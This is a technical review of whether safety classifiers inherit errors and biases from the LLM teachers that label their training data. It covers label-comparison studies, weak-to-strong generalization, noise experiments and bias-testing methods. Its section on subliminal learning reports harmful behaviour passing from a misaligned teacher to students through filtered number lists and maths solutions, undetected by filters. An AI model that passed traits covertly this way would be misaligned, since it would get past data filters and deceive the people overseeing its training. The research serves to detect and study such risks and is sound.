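Pangakis and Wolken report a median F1 gap of 0.039 between classifiers trained on human labels and those trained on model labels, and call the two comparable. That figure fits BERT, but the medians are 0.10 apart for DistilBERT and 0.13 apart for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's medians are less reliable because on a few tasks it flagged nothing, whichever kind of label it was trained on.

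The gap also varies widely between tasks. BERT did at least as well with GPT-4's labels as with human labels on six tasks and worse on eight. Its F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.34 on references to political groups in news headlines and posts, from 0.63 to 0.43 on tweets that criticise a scientific paper, and from 0.41 to 0.21 on hate speech. The mean gap over all 14 tasks is 0.06.

The task on political groups is one of the clearest cases of inherited bias in this literature, if the human labels are right. About 57 of the 1,000 test texts refer to such a group. The published scores imply that GPT-4 wrongly flagged about 105 of the others. BERT wrongly flagged about 170 after training on GPT-4's labels and about 13 after training on human ones. DistilBERT and RoBERTa showed the same pattern. As in the banter example, the classifier trained on GPT-4's labels made more of these errors than GPT-4 did.

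Pangakis and Wolken noticed a likely cause while adjusting the prompts. GPT-4's most common mistake was to flag texts whose language was only loosely associated with the category. At first, for instance, it labeled any speech that mentioned a foreign country as being about immigration. They corrected that prompt, but a student model can easily learn any similar errors that remain in the labels.

They also tried cleaning the labels by having GPT-4 label each text three times and dropping the texts on which its answers varied. The remaining labels were more accurate, yet BERT's average F1 fell by 0.004, perhaps partly because the training set shrank by about a fifth. Like other filters that compare repeated answers, this one also keeps the mistakes GPT-4 makes every time.

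### Four datasets and a smaller teacher

Lu and Smith (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*. They trained RoBERTa on film reviews, product descriptions, party manifestos and tweets, using either the datasets' own labels or labels from Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters. For the tweets, the task was to tell hate speech from merely offensive language. They trained each classifier five times. The table gives the average macro-F1 and, in brackets, the share of test texts classified the same way in all five runs.

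| | Original labels | 3-billion teacher | 7-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8 (90%) | 93.3 (90%) | 92.9 (87%) |
| Product categories | 96.2 (95%) | 66.6 (70%) | 92.9 (69%) |
| Party manifestos | 79.4 (82%) | 41.9 (50%) | 60.6 (30%) |
| Hateful and offensive tweets | 75.2 (89%) | 65.2 (47%) | 56.5 (77%) |

The losses were negligible on film reviews but severe on the manifestos and tweets, where both teacher and student did worst on the rarer classes. The larger teacher produced the worse student on the tweets, though its F1 varied by about five points between runs.

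Classifiers trained on model labels also stopped improving at a smaller training set size than those trained on human labels. Lu and Smith attribute this to errors in the teacher model's labels, which adding more texts cannot correct.

They suggest, but don't prove, that the instability arises where the teacher's labels are furthest from the truth. The tipping point could also explain it. If a teacher labels some kind of text inconsistently, the student's score for that text ends up near one half, and small differences between training runs can then flip the verdict on all of it.

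Lu and Smith tried two remedies with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, both of which replaced some of its labels with human ones. The first replaced the labels about which the teacher was least certain, and recovered 26% of the lost F1 on the tweets and 10% on the manifestos. The second prompted the teacher several times with different examples and replaced every label that changed. It recovered 94% on the tweets and 92% on the manifestos, far more than the 60% to 75% that the paper's introduction gives for the two remedies. But a small teacher may change its answer often on hard tasks, so the student may have been trained largely on human labels. Neither remedy corrects the label of a text on which the teacher is both certain and wrong.

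### Why the two studies disagree

GPT-4 is a much stronger teacher than a 7-billion-parameter model, and Pangakis and Wolken used human labels to adjust its prompts. Lu and Smith gave their teachers three examples and used the answers as labels.

The size of the training set also matters. BERT's median F1 rose from 0.34 with 250 human labels to 0.62 with 1,000, so it was probably still improving. The BERT trained on GPT-4's labels was already within 0.006 of GPT-4. More labels would probably have helped the BERT trained on human labels more, so the gap between the two at 1,000 texts may understate the gap at 5,000. A student model can still outperform its teacher if the teacher's errors are random. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier for biased wording in news on labels decided by a vote of three open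 models, and it beat all three by 5% to 9% on a correlation measure.

Whether model labels are "comparable" to human ones also depends on how many human labels a researcher can afford. A classifier trained directly on only 250 human labels reaches a median F1 of 0.34. If the researcher instead uses those labels to adjust GPT-4's prompt and trains the classifier on GPT-4's labels, the median F1 is 0.59. Pangakis and Wolken estimate that 1,000 labels cost $15 from GPT-4 and $124 to $187 from people. GPT-4's labels are therefore a good bargain for someone counting headlines, but less obviously so for someone blocking messages.

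On the tasks closest to safety, the two studies hardly disagree. Model labels cost BERT 20 points of F1 on hate speech in the first study, and cost RoBERTa 10 or 19 points on hateful and offensive tweets in the second. (The first figure is the F1 for hate speech alone and the second an average over classes, so they are only roughly alike.)

### A comparison on hate speech from 2026

Newer teacher models do better. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments. The researchers used 3,800 of these for training and kept the other 1,200, each labelled by several workers, for development and testing. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labelled the same training comments and about 21,000 more. Both the workers and the models judged whether each comment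 refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively.

| Macro-F1, average of 10 runs | Human, 3,800 | GPT-5.2, 3,800 | GPT-5.2, all | Qwen3.5, 3,800 | Qwen3.5, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 | 0.708 | 0.739 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 | 0.724 | 0.748 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 | 0.716 | 0.724 |
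| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 | 0.692 | 0.730 |

With equal numbers of labels, GPT-5.2's were about as good as the crowd workers', and Qwen3.5's were slightly worse. With all the comments included, GPT-5.2's labels gave better results on three of the four student models. They cost $28, compared with $316 for the human training labels.

However, the human training labels were less reliable than the test labels, because each came from one worker while the test labels were majority votes. The workers' average kappa of 0.47 implies that two of them disagreed on about 18% of comments. If their errors were independent and evenly spread, each worker departed from the consensus about 10% of the time. Training on such labels takes about 1.6 times as many texts as training on clean ones, by the bound that Diochnos reproduces. The experiment therefore compares GPT-5.2 with one crowd worker per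 comment, which is a realistic alternative but not the best labeling people can do.

Kazemi, Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, found instead that human labels gave slightly better results on cyberbullying messages. BERT reached 81.5% accuracy when trained on human labels and 79.1% when trained on a model's labels.

There seems to be no comparison on this scale for guard models that read chatbots' prompts and responses. The nearest is Ferrao and colleagues' small experiment with relabelled WildGuard prompts, in which the gain from human labels could be due to chance.

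### Equal scores and different errors

F1 counts errors without regard to which texts they fall on, so a small gap in F1 does not rule out inherited bias. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 texts are unsafe and 1,000 of the safe ones are banter. Two classifiers each miss 400 unsafe texts and wrongly flag 400 safe ones. The first flags 5% of the banter because its false alarms are spread evenly over the safe texts, while the second flags 40% because all its false alarms are banter. Both have an F1 of 0.80, and their precision, recall, accuracy and kappa with human labels are also identical.

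Hakimi and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label the comments using one overall question instead of two. On comments about welfare and economic competition, it flagged a share 28.7 percentage points higher than people did, compared with 0.7 points higher under the two-question prompt. Yet students trained on the two full sets of labels differed by at most 0.021 in F1. On comments about border control, every version of both teachers flagged a share 45 to 63 points higher than people did, with almost no effect on the overall scores. These gaps were measured in the teachers' labels, so they don't show how much the students inherited.

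Students trained on model labels tended to be more confident in their errors. Those trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors, compared with 11% to 30% for GPT-5.2's students and 21% to 39% for Qwen3.5's. Moderators who review only uncertain verdicts would therefore see a smaller share of the mistakes made by the two models' students. However, these students also trained on over six times as many comments, which could itself have made them more confident.

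Precision and recall can reveal a difference that F1 hides. In a set of 1,000 texts with 160 in the target category, BERT's median scores from Pangakis and Wolken's tasks imply that it would raise about 35 false alarms when trained on human labels and about 118 when trained on GPT-4's, although the F1 scores differ by only 0.02. Other teacher models also flag more texts than people do. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, a 2026 study of model-written hate speech, gpt-5-mini labeled 748 texts hateful that people had not, and did the reverse for 270. But the direction depends on the teacher. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), reports that models trained only to follow instructions tended to flag too little abuse, whereas chat models trained further on human preferences tended to flag too much.

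If a classifier flags too much or too little overall, a developer can correct it by moving the threshold, but an error tied to one feature of the text is harder to notice and fix. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared model labels with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd worker flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Measuring agreement with the crowd did not reveal the problem, because on a sample Haiku agreed with the crowd more (kappa 0.31) than Gemma, a smaller model, did (0.26). Yet Haiku's ratings made toxicity appear to rise in deeper replies, where people address each other more often, while the crowd's labels and Gemma's both showed a slight fall. Yue and Vance did not train a classifier on Haiku's labels, but any such classifier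 that can detect the word "you" could learn this error.

### When the annotators are wrong

All these scores treat the human label as correct. Defenders of model labels usually argue that the teacher is sometimes right where the annotators were careless, so some of what looks like inherited bias is an improvement.

*A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues, 2025) checked this on 200 sentences about the minimum wage, which models had to classify as arguments for it, arguments against it or neither. GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators on 31 sentences and o3-mini on 35. The researchers re-read these sentences and decided that the model was right and the annotators wrong in 13 of GPT-4o's cases and 10 of o3-mini's. The models were wrong in the other 18 and 25, and in a few of those the annotators were wrong too.

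These corrections would raise GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.5% to 91%. Pietroń and colleagues call that conclusion premature because they did not re-read the 169 sentences on which GPT-4o and the annotators agreed. The check of WildGuard's test set had the same limitation. If GPT-4o and the annotators were both wrong on 5% of the 169 sentences, GPT-4o's true accuracy would be about 87%. Some of the annotators' "errors" may also come from applying a different rule. GPT-4o was often right to answer "no argument" because a sentence out of context did not clearly support either side, but an annotator who assumed the context of a debate could reasonably have answered otherwise.

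In a sounder check by Hakimi and colleagues, an expert relabelled 120 comments from the whole test set, not only disputed ones, without seeing the crowd workers' labels. The expert agreed with the workers' majority vote on 88.3% of the comments, and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous. The majority vote was therefore a decent standard, but its 14 disagreements with the expert are more than enough to obscure a gap of two or three points between student models.

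Errors in the human labels can also make one student score better than another. Pangakis and Wolken argue that such errors would affect all their models alike and leave the comparison intact. That holds for random errors, but a systematic error favours the student trained on the same annotators' labels. Some of the 170 apparent false alarms on political groups could be references that the crowd workers missed, but nobody re-read them to check.

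Some texts remain ambiguous even on re-reading. One of the TikTok comments reads, in translation, "We take people as they are and not as they should be", followed by "Leitkultur", the idea that immigrants should adopt the national culture, and an emoji that suggests sarcasm. The writer could be mocking either the tolerance or the Leitkultur. On the most contested topics, pairs of workers agreed on only 56% to 69% of comments. Hakimi and colleagues therefore also scored the students against estimates of how likely people were to call each comment hostile, and the same three students still scored higher when trained on GPT-5.2's full set of labels.

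The teacher was at fault in most of the disagreements that Pietroń and colleagues re-read, and it took people to find the exceptions. But classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels mostly beat those trained on human labels, even though the test should have favoured the human-trained ones because the same six workers had labelled both the training and the test comments. Human labels also reflect the outlook of the people who assign them, as with annotators who don't know Singlish. The six workers who decided what counts as hostility towards immigrants all lived in Germany, and most of them were white.

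## Experiments with a known error or bias in the teacher

Researchers can start from labels they trust, corrupt some of them in a known way, and check which errors the student repeats. They can also give the teacher a bias or preference and look for it in the student. Because they choose the error or bias, they don't have to infer it from the teacher's disagreements with human annotators, who may be wrong themselves, as they do when comparing human labels with model labels.

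### Errors that a student can predict

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained large OpenAI models on labels from much smaller ones. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the small models stood in for the people. The models are now old, but the design is still useful because they also trained copies of the large models on the correct labels, a control that most studies of safety classifiers lack.

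The researchers measured how much of the gap between the supervisor and this control the student closed:

(student − supervisor) / (control − supervisor).

A score of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with all correct labels. In one experiment with images, the supervisor was 56.6% accurate, the student 64.2% and the control 74.9%, so the student recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 42% of the gap.

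An appendix to the paper tests how the type of error affects the student. The task was to judge whether an answer to a science question was correct. The researchers ran each question through a language model and recorded its internal state as a list of numbers. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first k numbers in the list, and the student was a linear classifier that used more of them. The supervisor learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions, then labelled another 13,000 for the student. The researchers compared three kinds of error:

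- Fully imitable errors came straight from the supervisor. The student had all the information the supervisor had, so it could in principle reproduce every label. It did little better than the supervisor, and agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.
- Random errors came from flipping correct labels by chance until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's. The student became much more accurate than the labels it learned from.
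- Mixed errors came from a supervisor that used 300 numbers, with random flips added to its labels. The student ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

The mixed case, in which the supervisor makes both random and systematic errors, most resembles a real teacher. The student averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the theory of cross-entropy training predicts. Even when the student could have learned to imitate all of the supervisor's errors, it did not match the supervisor on every question, probably because it was trained on limited data with a mild penalty on large weights.

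Burns and colleagues then fine-tuned full language models on several sets of labels with the same error rate but different errors. One set had wrong labels on the longest texts, another on the shortest, and others on the texts that were hardest or easiest for the control model. The students' accuracy varied widely between sets, and they learned the errors on long texts especially fast. When the errors were random, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. When the errors came from a real small model, the student often improved at first and then began to learn them. If a teacher wrongly flags long prompts, a safety classifier trained on its labels would therefore learn that mistake easily.

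In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict to each text, so the student only had to copy it. On average, the student recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% without the added sentence.

### Larger students copied fewer errors

In the main experiments, Burns and colleagues used 22 language tasks, each with two possible answers. The students almost always beat their supervisors, and the largest often recovered more than half of the gap. But the students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, a task close to what JudgeLM does.

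The students still copied some errors. They consistently agreed with their supervisors, often at a rate higher than the supervisors' accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%. Both can be right on at most 70%, so the student must repeat the supervisor's wrong answers on at least 10%, which is a third of the supervisor's errors.

Larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller students. This is surprising because a larger model has more capacity to learn a complicated pattern of mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model may have trouble fitting another model's errors when fine-tuning data is limited. A larger model may also have learned enough in pretraining to favour the right answer despite a wrong label.

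Safety distillation usually runs the other way, from a large teacher to a small student, so this result is only mildly reassuring. A small student has less knowledge of its own to override a wrong label. But it may also be unable to detect what triggers the teacher's errors, in which case it will average over them, which could help or hurt. The trend among students larger than their supervisors doesn't show which effect is stronger. The amount of data matters too. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained to fit the supervisor's labels should imitate it perfectly, and some safety classifiers train on more than a million labelled texts.

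When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, even within the first pass through the data. Stopping when true accuracy peaked increased the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks by 15 percentage points. Stopping when the student best matched held-out labels from the supervisor gave only about a third of that gain. Finding the true peak requires correct labels, so a developer of a safety classifier would need human reference labels to do the same.

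Two other methods reduced the harm from wrong labels. The first adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own verdicts, even when they differ from the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer errors. But the method made smaller students perform slightly worse, so it may not suit a small safety classifier.

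The second method fine-tunes the student on the supervisor's labels, then trains a new final layer on correct labels. It reached 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for a new final layer without the fine-tuning and 82% for full training on correct labels. The supervisor's labels therefore helped the student form useful internal features, even though some were wrong. A developer with a few human labels could try this on a safety classifier, although the experiment does not show how many labels are needed.

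Keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped less. It improved the student when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping when 70% to 80% were. Most teachers of safety classifiers are more accurate than that.

### Random noise in a guard model's labels

In June 2026, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* reported a similar test on safety data. LeanGuard, a guard model with 395 million parameters, was trained on GuardReasoner's corpus after some of the labels were flipped. T5, a 220-million-parameter model that writes its verdict as text, was trained the same way for comparison. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

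| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 |
| T5 | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 |

LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels flipped, and T5 lost nearly twice as much. The flips were symmetric (every label had the same chance of being flipped, whatever the text), so the test measures only the effect of random errors.

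The loss is about as large as we should expect from random errors. Under the bound that Diochnos reproduces, an error rate of 25% requires four times as many texts as clean labels would, so it should do about as much harm as discarding three quarters of the corpus. LeanGuard scored 81.43 when trained on a quarter of the corpus with no labels flipped, which is between its scores at 20% and 30% noise.

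This test can't support the paper's conclusion that LeanGuard is robust to "realistic label noise". Most of the corpus comes from WildGuard, so any systematic errors in GPT-4's labels are present in every column of the table, including the one with no flipped labels.

The paper also tests whether a guard that writes out its reasoning makes better decisions. When the researcher resampled the reasoning several times and took a majority vote, the verdict changed on only 5% of inputs. A simple classifier applied to the guard's internal state gave the same average probability of harm, about 0.67, early in the reasoning and at the end. The verdict seems to be fixed before the guard writes its reasoning, so having a student reason first would probably correct few of the errors it has learned. The paper does not test this directly, because it flips labels only for models that give a verdict without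 reasoning.

### Softer labels and gaps between groups

*What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) tested whether soft labels affect how a student treats different groups. The study varied the temperature, T, a number that divides a model's raw scores before the model converts them into probabilities. A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together, so a post that a teacher rates 95% likely to be toxic at T = 1 would get 64% at T = 5 and 57% at T = 10.

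One of their datasets was HateXplain, a set of social media posts that people had labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers merged the first two labels into "toxic". BERT was the teacher and DistilBERT, a smaller version of it, was the student. They compared posts that mention gender with those that don't, and did the same for race. Besides the demographic parity difference, they measured the equalized odds difference. This is the larger of two gaps between groups, one in how often the classifier catches toxic posts and the other in how often it wrongly flags normal ones. All figures are percentages, and smaller gaps are better.

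| | Accuracy | Equalized odds, gender | Demographic parity, gender | Equalized odds, race | Demographic parity, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 75.8 | 1.63 | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.64 |
| Student without a teacher | 73.3 | 4.79 | 2.87 | 6.41 | 3.16 |
| Student, T = 1 | 73.6 | 4.35 | 2.74 | 6.18 | 3.02 |
| Student, T = 5 | 74.1 | 2.97 | 1.23 | 3.78 | 1.97 |
| Student, T = 9 | 73.7 | 1.28 | 0.76 | 2.99 | 1.16 |

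The gaps shrank as the temperature rose, while accuracy barely changed. At T = 9, the student had smaller gaps than its teacher on three of the four measures, but its equalized odds difference for race was still more than twice the teacher's.

The student trained only on human labels had the widest gaps between groups, and learning from the teacher narrowed them, which is the reverse of inherited bias. However, this teacher treated the groups more evenly than the small student did on its own, and a teacher with a strong bias could widen the gaps.

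An experiment with images suggests that softer labels could pass on more of any bias a teacher has against a group. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou counted how many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes showed a significant difference between the student's accuracy and the teacher's, each measured relative to the model's overall accuracy. The count fell from 314 at a temperature of T = 2 to 86 at T = 10, and about 50 would be expected by chance. Raising the temperature, which softens the labels, therefore made the student's strengths and weaknesses more like its teacher's.

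The HateXplain result has other limits as a guide to safety classifiers. The students also learned from the human labels, at a weight of 20%, so the experiment did not test training on the teacher's labels alone. The measures compare posts that mention race with posts that don't, so they could show no gap even if a classifier treated posts about Black people very differently from posts about Asian people. In the image experiments, the benefit disappeared at temperatures of 20 and above, where the teacher's probabilities became nearly equal and carried little information. Many safety datasets store only the teacher's verdict, so developers who use them have no probabilities to soften.

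### Students that rely more on shortcuts

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri, 2025) examines what happens when a developer removes some of a teacher's bias before distilling the teacher. The biases were shortcuts, features that usually accompany the right answer in the training data but do not determine it. For example, a classifier of bird photos may use a lake in the background as a sign that the bird is a waterbird.

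In one study, researchers trained teacher models with ordinary training and with eight methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts, then trained smaller student models to match the teachers' raw scores. The tasks included judging how two sentences relate, finding duplicate questions and classifying photos. The researchers tested each model on familiar examples, which resembled the training data, and on hard examples, in which shortcuts tend to give the wrong answer.

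On average, students scored 5.1 points below their teachers on familiar examples and 7.3 points below on hard ones. The paper measures reliance on shortcuts as the difference between a model's two scores, so it should be 2.2 points higher in students than in teachers. The paper's summary table instead gives 12.7.

Students generally agreed with their teachers on familiar examples but often disagreed with them on hard ones. Some students got hard examples right that their teachers got wrong. A developer who measures agreement only on texts like the training data would not notice these differences.

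Cheng and colleagues found that students relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, and suggest that a student might amplify whatever bias remains in a partly debiased teacher. But most of the students' extra weakness probably came from their small size. When the researchers trained models of the same size with the same methods but without a teacher, those models scored within about a point of the students on hard text examples.

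The teacher may still have contributed a little. Distilled students scored slightly higher than the controls on familiar examples and about the same on hard ones, so the students had a wider gap between the two scores. Cheng and colleagues think that matching the teacher's scores may have introduced some of its remaining shortcuts. Pangakis and Wolken's political groups task is better evidence of amplification, because the student raised more false alarms than its teacher, and the control trained on human labels raised far fewer.

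A larger teacher did not reliably help. In one case, replacing a small student's teacher with a larger one widened the difference between the student's two scores from 6.5 to 8.1 points. Three remedies brought students closer to their teachers on the hard examples:

| | Average shortfall from the teacher, hard examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 7.3 |
| Training data with fewer shortcuts | 5.4 |
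| Distillation in steps, through models of intermediate size | 5.9 |
| Student initialised with the teacher's weights | 6.5 |

Better data helped most, probably because the shortcuts came from the data. Starting from the teacher's weights helped least, and it may also be risky, because shared weights allow a student to pick up traits unrelated to its training data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

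In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this effect subliminal learning. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers in the expected format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, this copy answered "owl" 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Fine-tuning on lists from a model without the owl prompt had no such effect.

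More worrying traits also passed to the student. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which also makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects. They had this teacher write lists of numbers and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on these lists gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. Another student, trained on the teacher's written solutions to school maths problems, gave harmful answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls, even though the researchers had removed wrong answers and any sign of harmful intent from the solutions.

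Filtering did not help, apparently because the data contained no recognisable message to remove. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), an earlier summary of the work, reports that neither prompted language models nor the researchers could reliably find traces of the traits in the data. Putting the lists in a model's prompt, instead of fine-tuning on them, did not transmit the traits.

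The trait passed reliably only when teacher and student started from the same model. Lists from GPT-4.1 nano had little effect on Qwen2.5, for example. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because they share starting weights.

A theorem in the paper explains why shared weights matter, and for squared error the argument is short. Suppose that training for the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small step d. On any input, this changes the teacher's output by about Jd, where J is the matrix of slopes of the output with respect to the weights. A student with the same starting weights takes a small step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. That step points in the direction JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The inner product of the two steps is

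d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever the input. If the teacher's step followed the gradient to reduce some loss, such as one that is lower when the model prefers owls, the student's step also reduces that loss unless the product is zero. This argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because its slopes are different.

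Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits. They gave the teacher extra outputs that stood for no digit, and trained the student to match only those outputs, using random inputs instead of digits. The student still learned to recognise digits with high accuracy when it began with the same weights as the teacher. This goes further than Hinton and colleagues' experiment with the missing digit 3, in which the student still saw other digits and the teacher's scores for them.

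Later work suggests that the teacher and student need not be related. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as most consistent when both models derive from the same model, but cites research by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a wide range of subjects. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) found that teacher and student need not share starting weights, pretraining data, size or architecture, and that transfer between two models could be stronger in one direction than in the other. In its soft-label experiments, students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every next token, which carry far more information than a single safe or unsafe label.

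### Preferences passed on through choices

*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, March 2026) tested a much narrower channel from teacher to student, in which the teacher only chose between texts that the student had written. This is closer to safety labelling, where the teacher judges existing texts.

The student and the judge were two copies of Qwen2.5 7B. For each prompt, the student wrote five continuations of a list of numbers. The researchers then scored each continuation c by how much more likely the judge found it when prompted to love a certain animal:

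score(c) = log P(c | animal prompt) − log P(c | neutral prompt).

The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The student trained towards the preferred continuations in the normal condition and towards the rejected ones in the swapped condition. If the choices carried the judge's preference, the normal condition should make the student favour the animal more than a control model does, and the swapped condition should make it favour the animal less.

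The researchers either fine-tuned the student on the chosen continuations alone or used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make one response more likely relative to another. They then asked the student multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. The table shows the change in preference for the target animal compared with the control, first for the normal condition and then for the swapped one. The paper does not state the unit, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing with each other.

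| | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen lists | +0.90 / −0.32 | +1.98 / −0.28 | +1.04 / −0.31 |
| DPO | +5.47 / −7.87 | +9.51 / −3.73 | +0.29 / −1.07 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | +2.13 / −4.44 | +8.01 / −4.12 | +4.47 / −0.01 |
| Lists written by the biased model | +6.52 | +1.40 | +4.64 |

Every change was in the expected direction. With DPO, the effect was large for cats and lions but small for pandas. The student from the normal condition gave the target animal a higher probability than the student from the swapped condition did on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas, where 50% would mean no difference. The published margins of error account for the number of questions, 50 per animal, but not for how much the results would vary if the researchers retrained the models.

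For all three animals, a second round of judging and training strengthened the effect of fine-tuning and weakened the effect of DPO. With DPO, the total difference between the two conditions for cats fell from 13.34 to 8.24. The abstract's statement that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds therefore holds only for fine-tuning.

Magistrali and colleagues describe the channel as one bit per comparison, but in their main experiment the judge picked a best and a worst continuation out of five, which allows 20 possible choices, or about 4.3 bits. The scoring rule also requires the judge's log-probabilities under two different prompts, whereas an ordinary judge gives only a verdict.

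The researchers also tried a more realistic judge, which read two continuations and chose one in writing, so each comparison gave only one bit. The effect mostly vanished or reversed. When the judge was Qwen2.5 with only a prompt to bias it, the student trained on normal labels favoured the target animal more than the student trained on swapped labels did on 0% of questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. Both students favoured the animal more than the control did on most questions, so the training seems to have shifted their preferences whether or not the labels were swapped. A judge that had itself been fine-tuned on data from a biased model did better for lions and pandas, but the result for cats was still reversed.

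None of these experiments shows subliminal learning in a safety classifier built on a different base model from its teacher's. Magistrali and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter model as teacher and student, and measured the student's favourite animal, not its safety verdicts. The HarmBench classifier learned from GPT-4's labels but started from Llama 2. Qwen3Guard is a closer match to its teachers, since the same developer made the models that labelled its data. But the two labelling models that the Qwen team names are many times larger, so they can't have started from the same weights. The October 2026 results make a different base model look like a weaker safeguard than it did in April, although they don't show that verdicts alone can pass a trait between unrelated models.

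In ordinary inherited bias, the student learns the error directly from the teacher's wrong labels, without any hidden signal. Subliminal learning would be a concern if a teacher wrongly flagged harmless posts about a religion, a developer removed all those posts from the training data, and the student still learned to flag such posts.

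## How to test a distilled classifier for inherited bias

A developer can use reference labels to find the errors that a student shares with its teacher, but needs a second student, trained on human labels, to tell which of those errors are inherited. The reference labels and the second student are both expensive, so the developer should start with a cheaper check that can rule out a bad teacher before any training.

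### Scoring the teacher before training

The developer has people label a sample of the training texts and compares their labels with the teacher's. A small sample can be enough to reject the worst teachers. Lewis and Fu (2026), in *Training Lightweight Gaze Models without Target Gaze Annotation*, trained small vision models to estimate where a person in a video is looking. They kept the student and the training data fixed and changed only the source of the labels. Ranking the model-made label sets by their error, measured before training, gave almost the same order as ranking the students by theirs (a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect). Ten human-labelled clips were enough to identify the two best teachers in 95% of random draws, but not to tell which of the two was better.

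The teacher's average error rate is only a rough guide to the student's errors, because students average out some of the teacher's errors and amplify others, as in the banter example. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves for a class of simple linear students that a teacher's value depends on its errors after the student's learning has transformed them, and that determining this value requires some clean labels. The developer should therefore sort the teacher's errors by kind of text and add texts of any kind that is rare or suspect. A hundred harmless texts of one kind are usually enough to show whether the teacher's error rate on them is above or below the tipping point of one half. If the teacher wrongly flags 35 of them, the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 44%, which is safely below one half.

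Where people disagree with each other, the developer also needs to know how much disagreement to accept from the teacher. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, compare the model with a typical annotator. Their AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per text, and about 100 texts are often enough. A program resamples the texts many times. Each time, it draws three human labels per text and computes their agreement, R_h, using a measure similar to kappa. It then replaces one of the three labels with the model's and computes the new agreement, R_m. The model passes if

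R_m + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) > R_h

in at least 95% of the resamples. In other words, it may increase the disagreement among the labels by at most about 10%.

When prompted to reason step by step, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs, and none passed on a dataset of hate speech. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, four models passed, each with its best prompt. When Omar and colleagues ran the test separately for each of 13 demographic groups of annotators, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

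Passing the test means little when annotators barely agree with each other. Agreement on DICES-350 was 0.20, the lowest level at which Omar and colleagues recommend the test, and at that level a teacher can pass even if agreement falls to 0.12. The test also can't detect errors that the teacher shares with the annotators. For example, if annotators who don't know Singlish flag most comments containing "siao", a teacher that does the same will pass. Even a teacher that matches a typical annotator may produce worse training labels than a group of people would, because different people's mistakes partly cancel out, while one model can repeat the same mistake throughout the training set.

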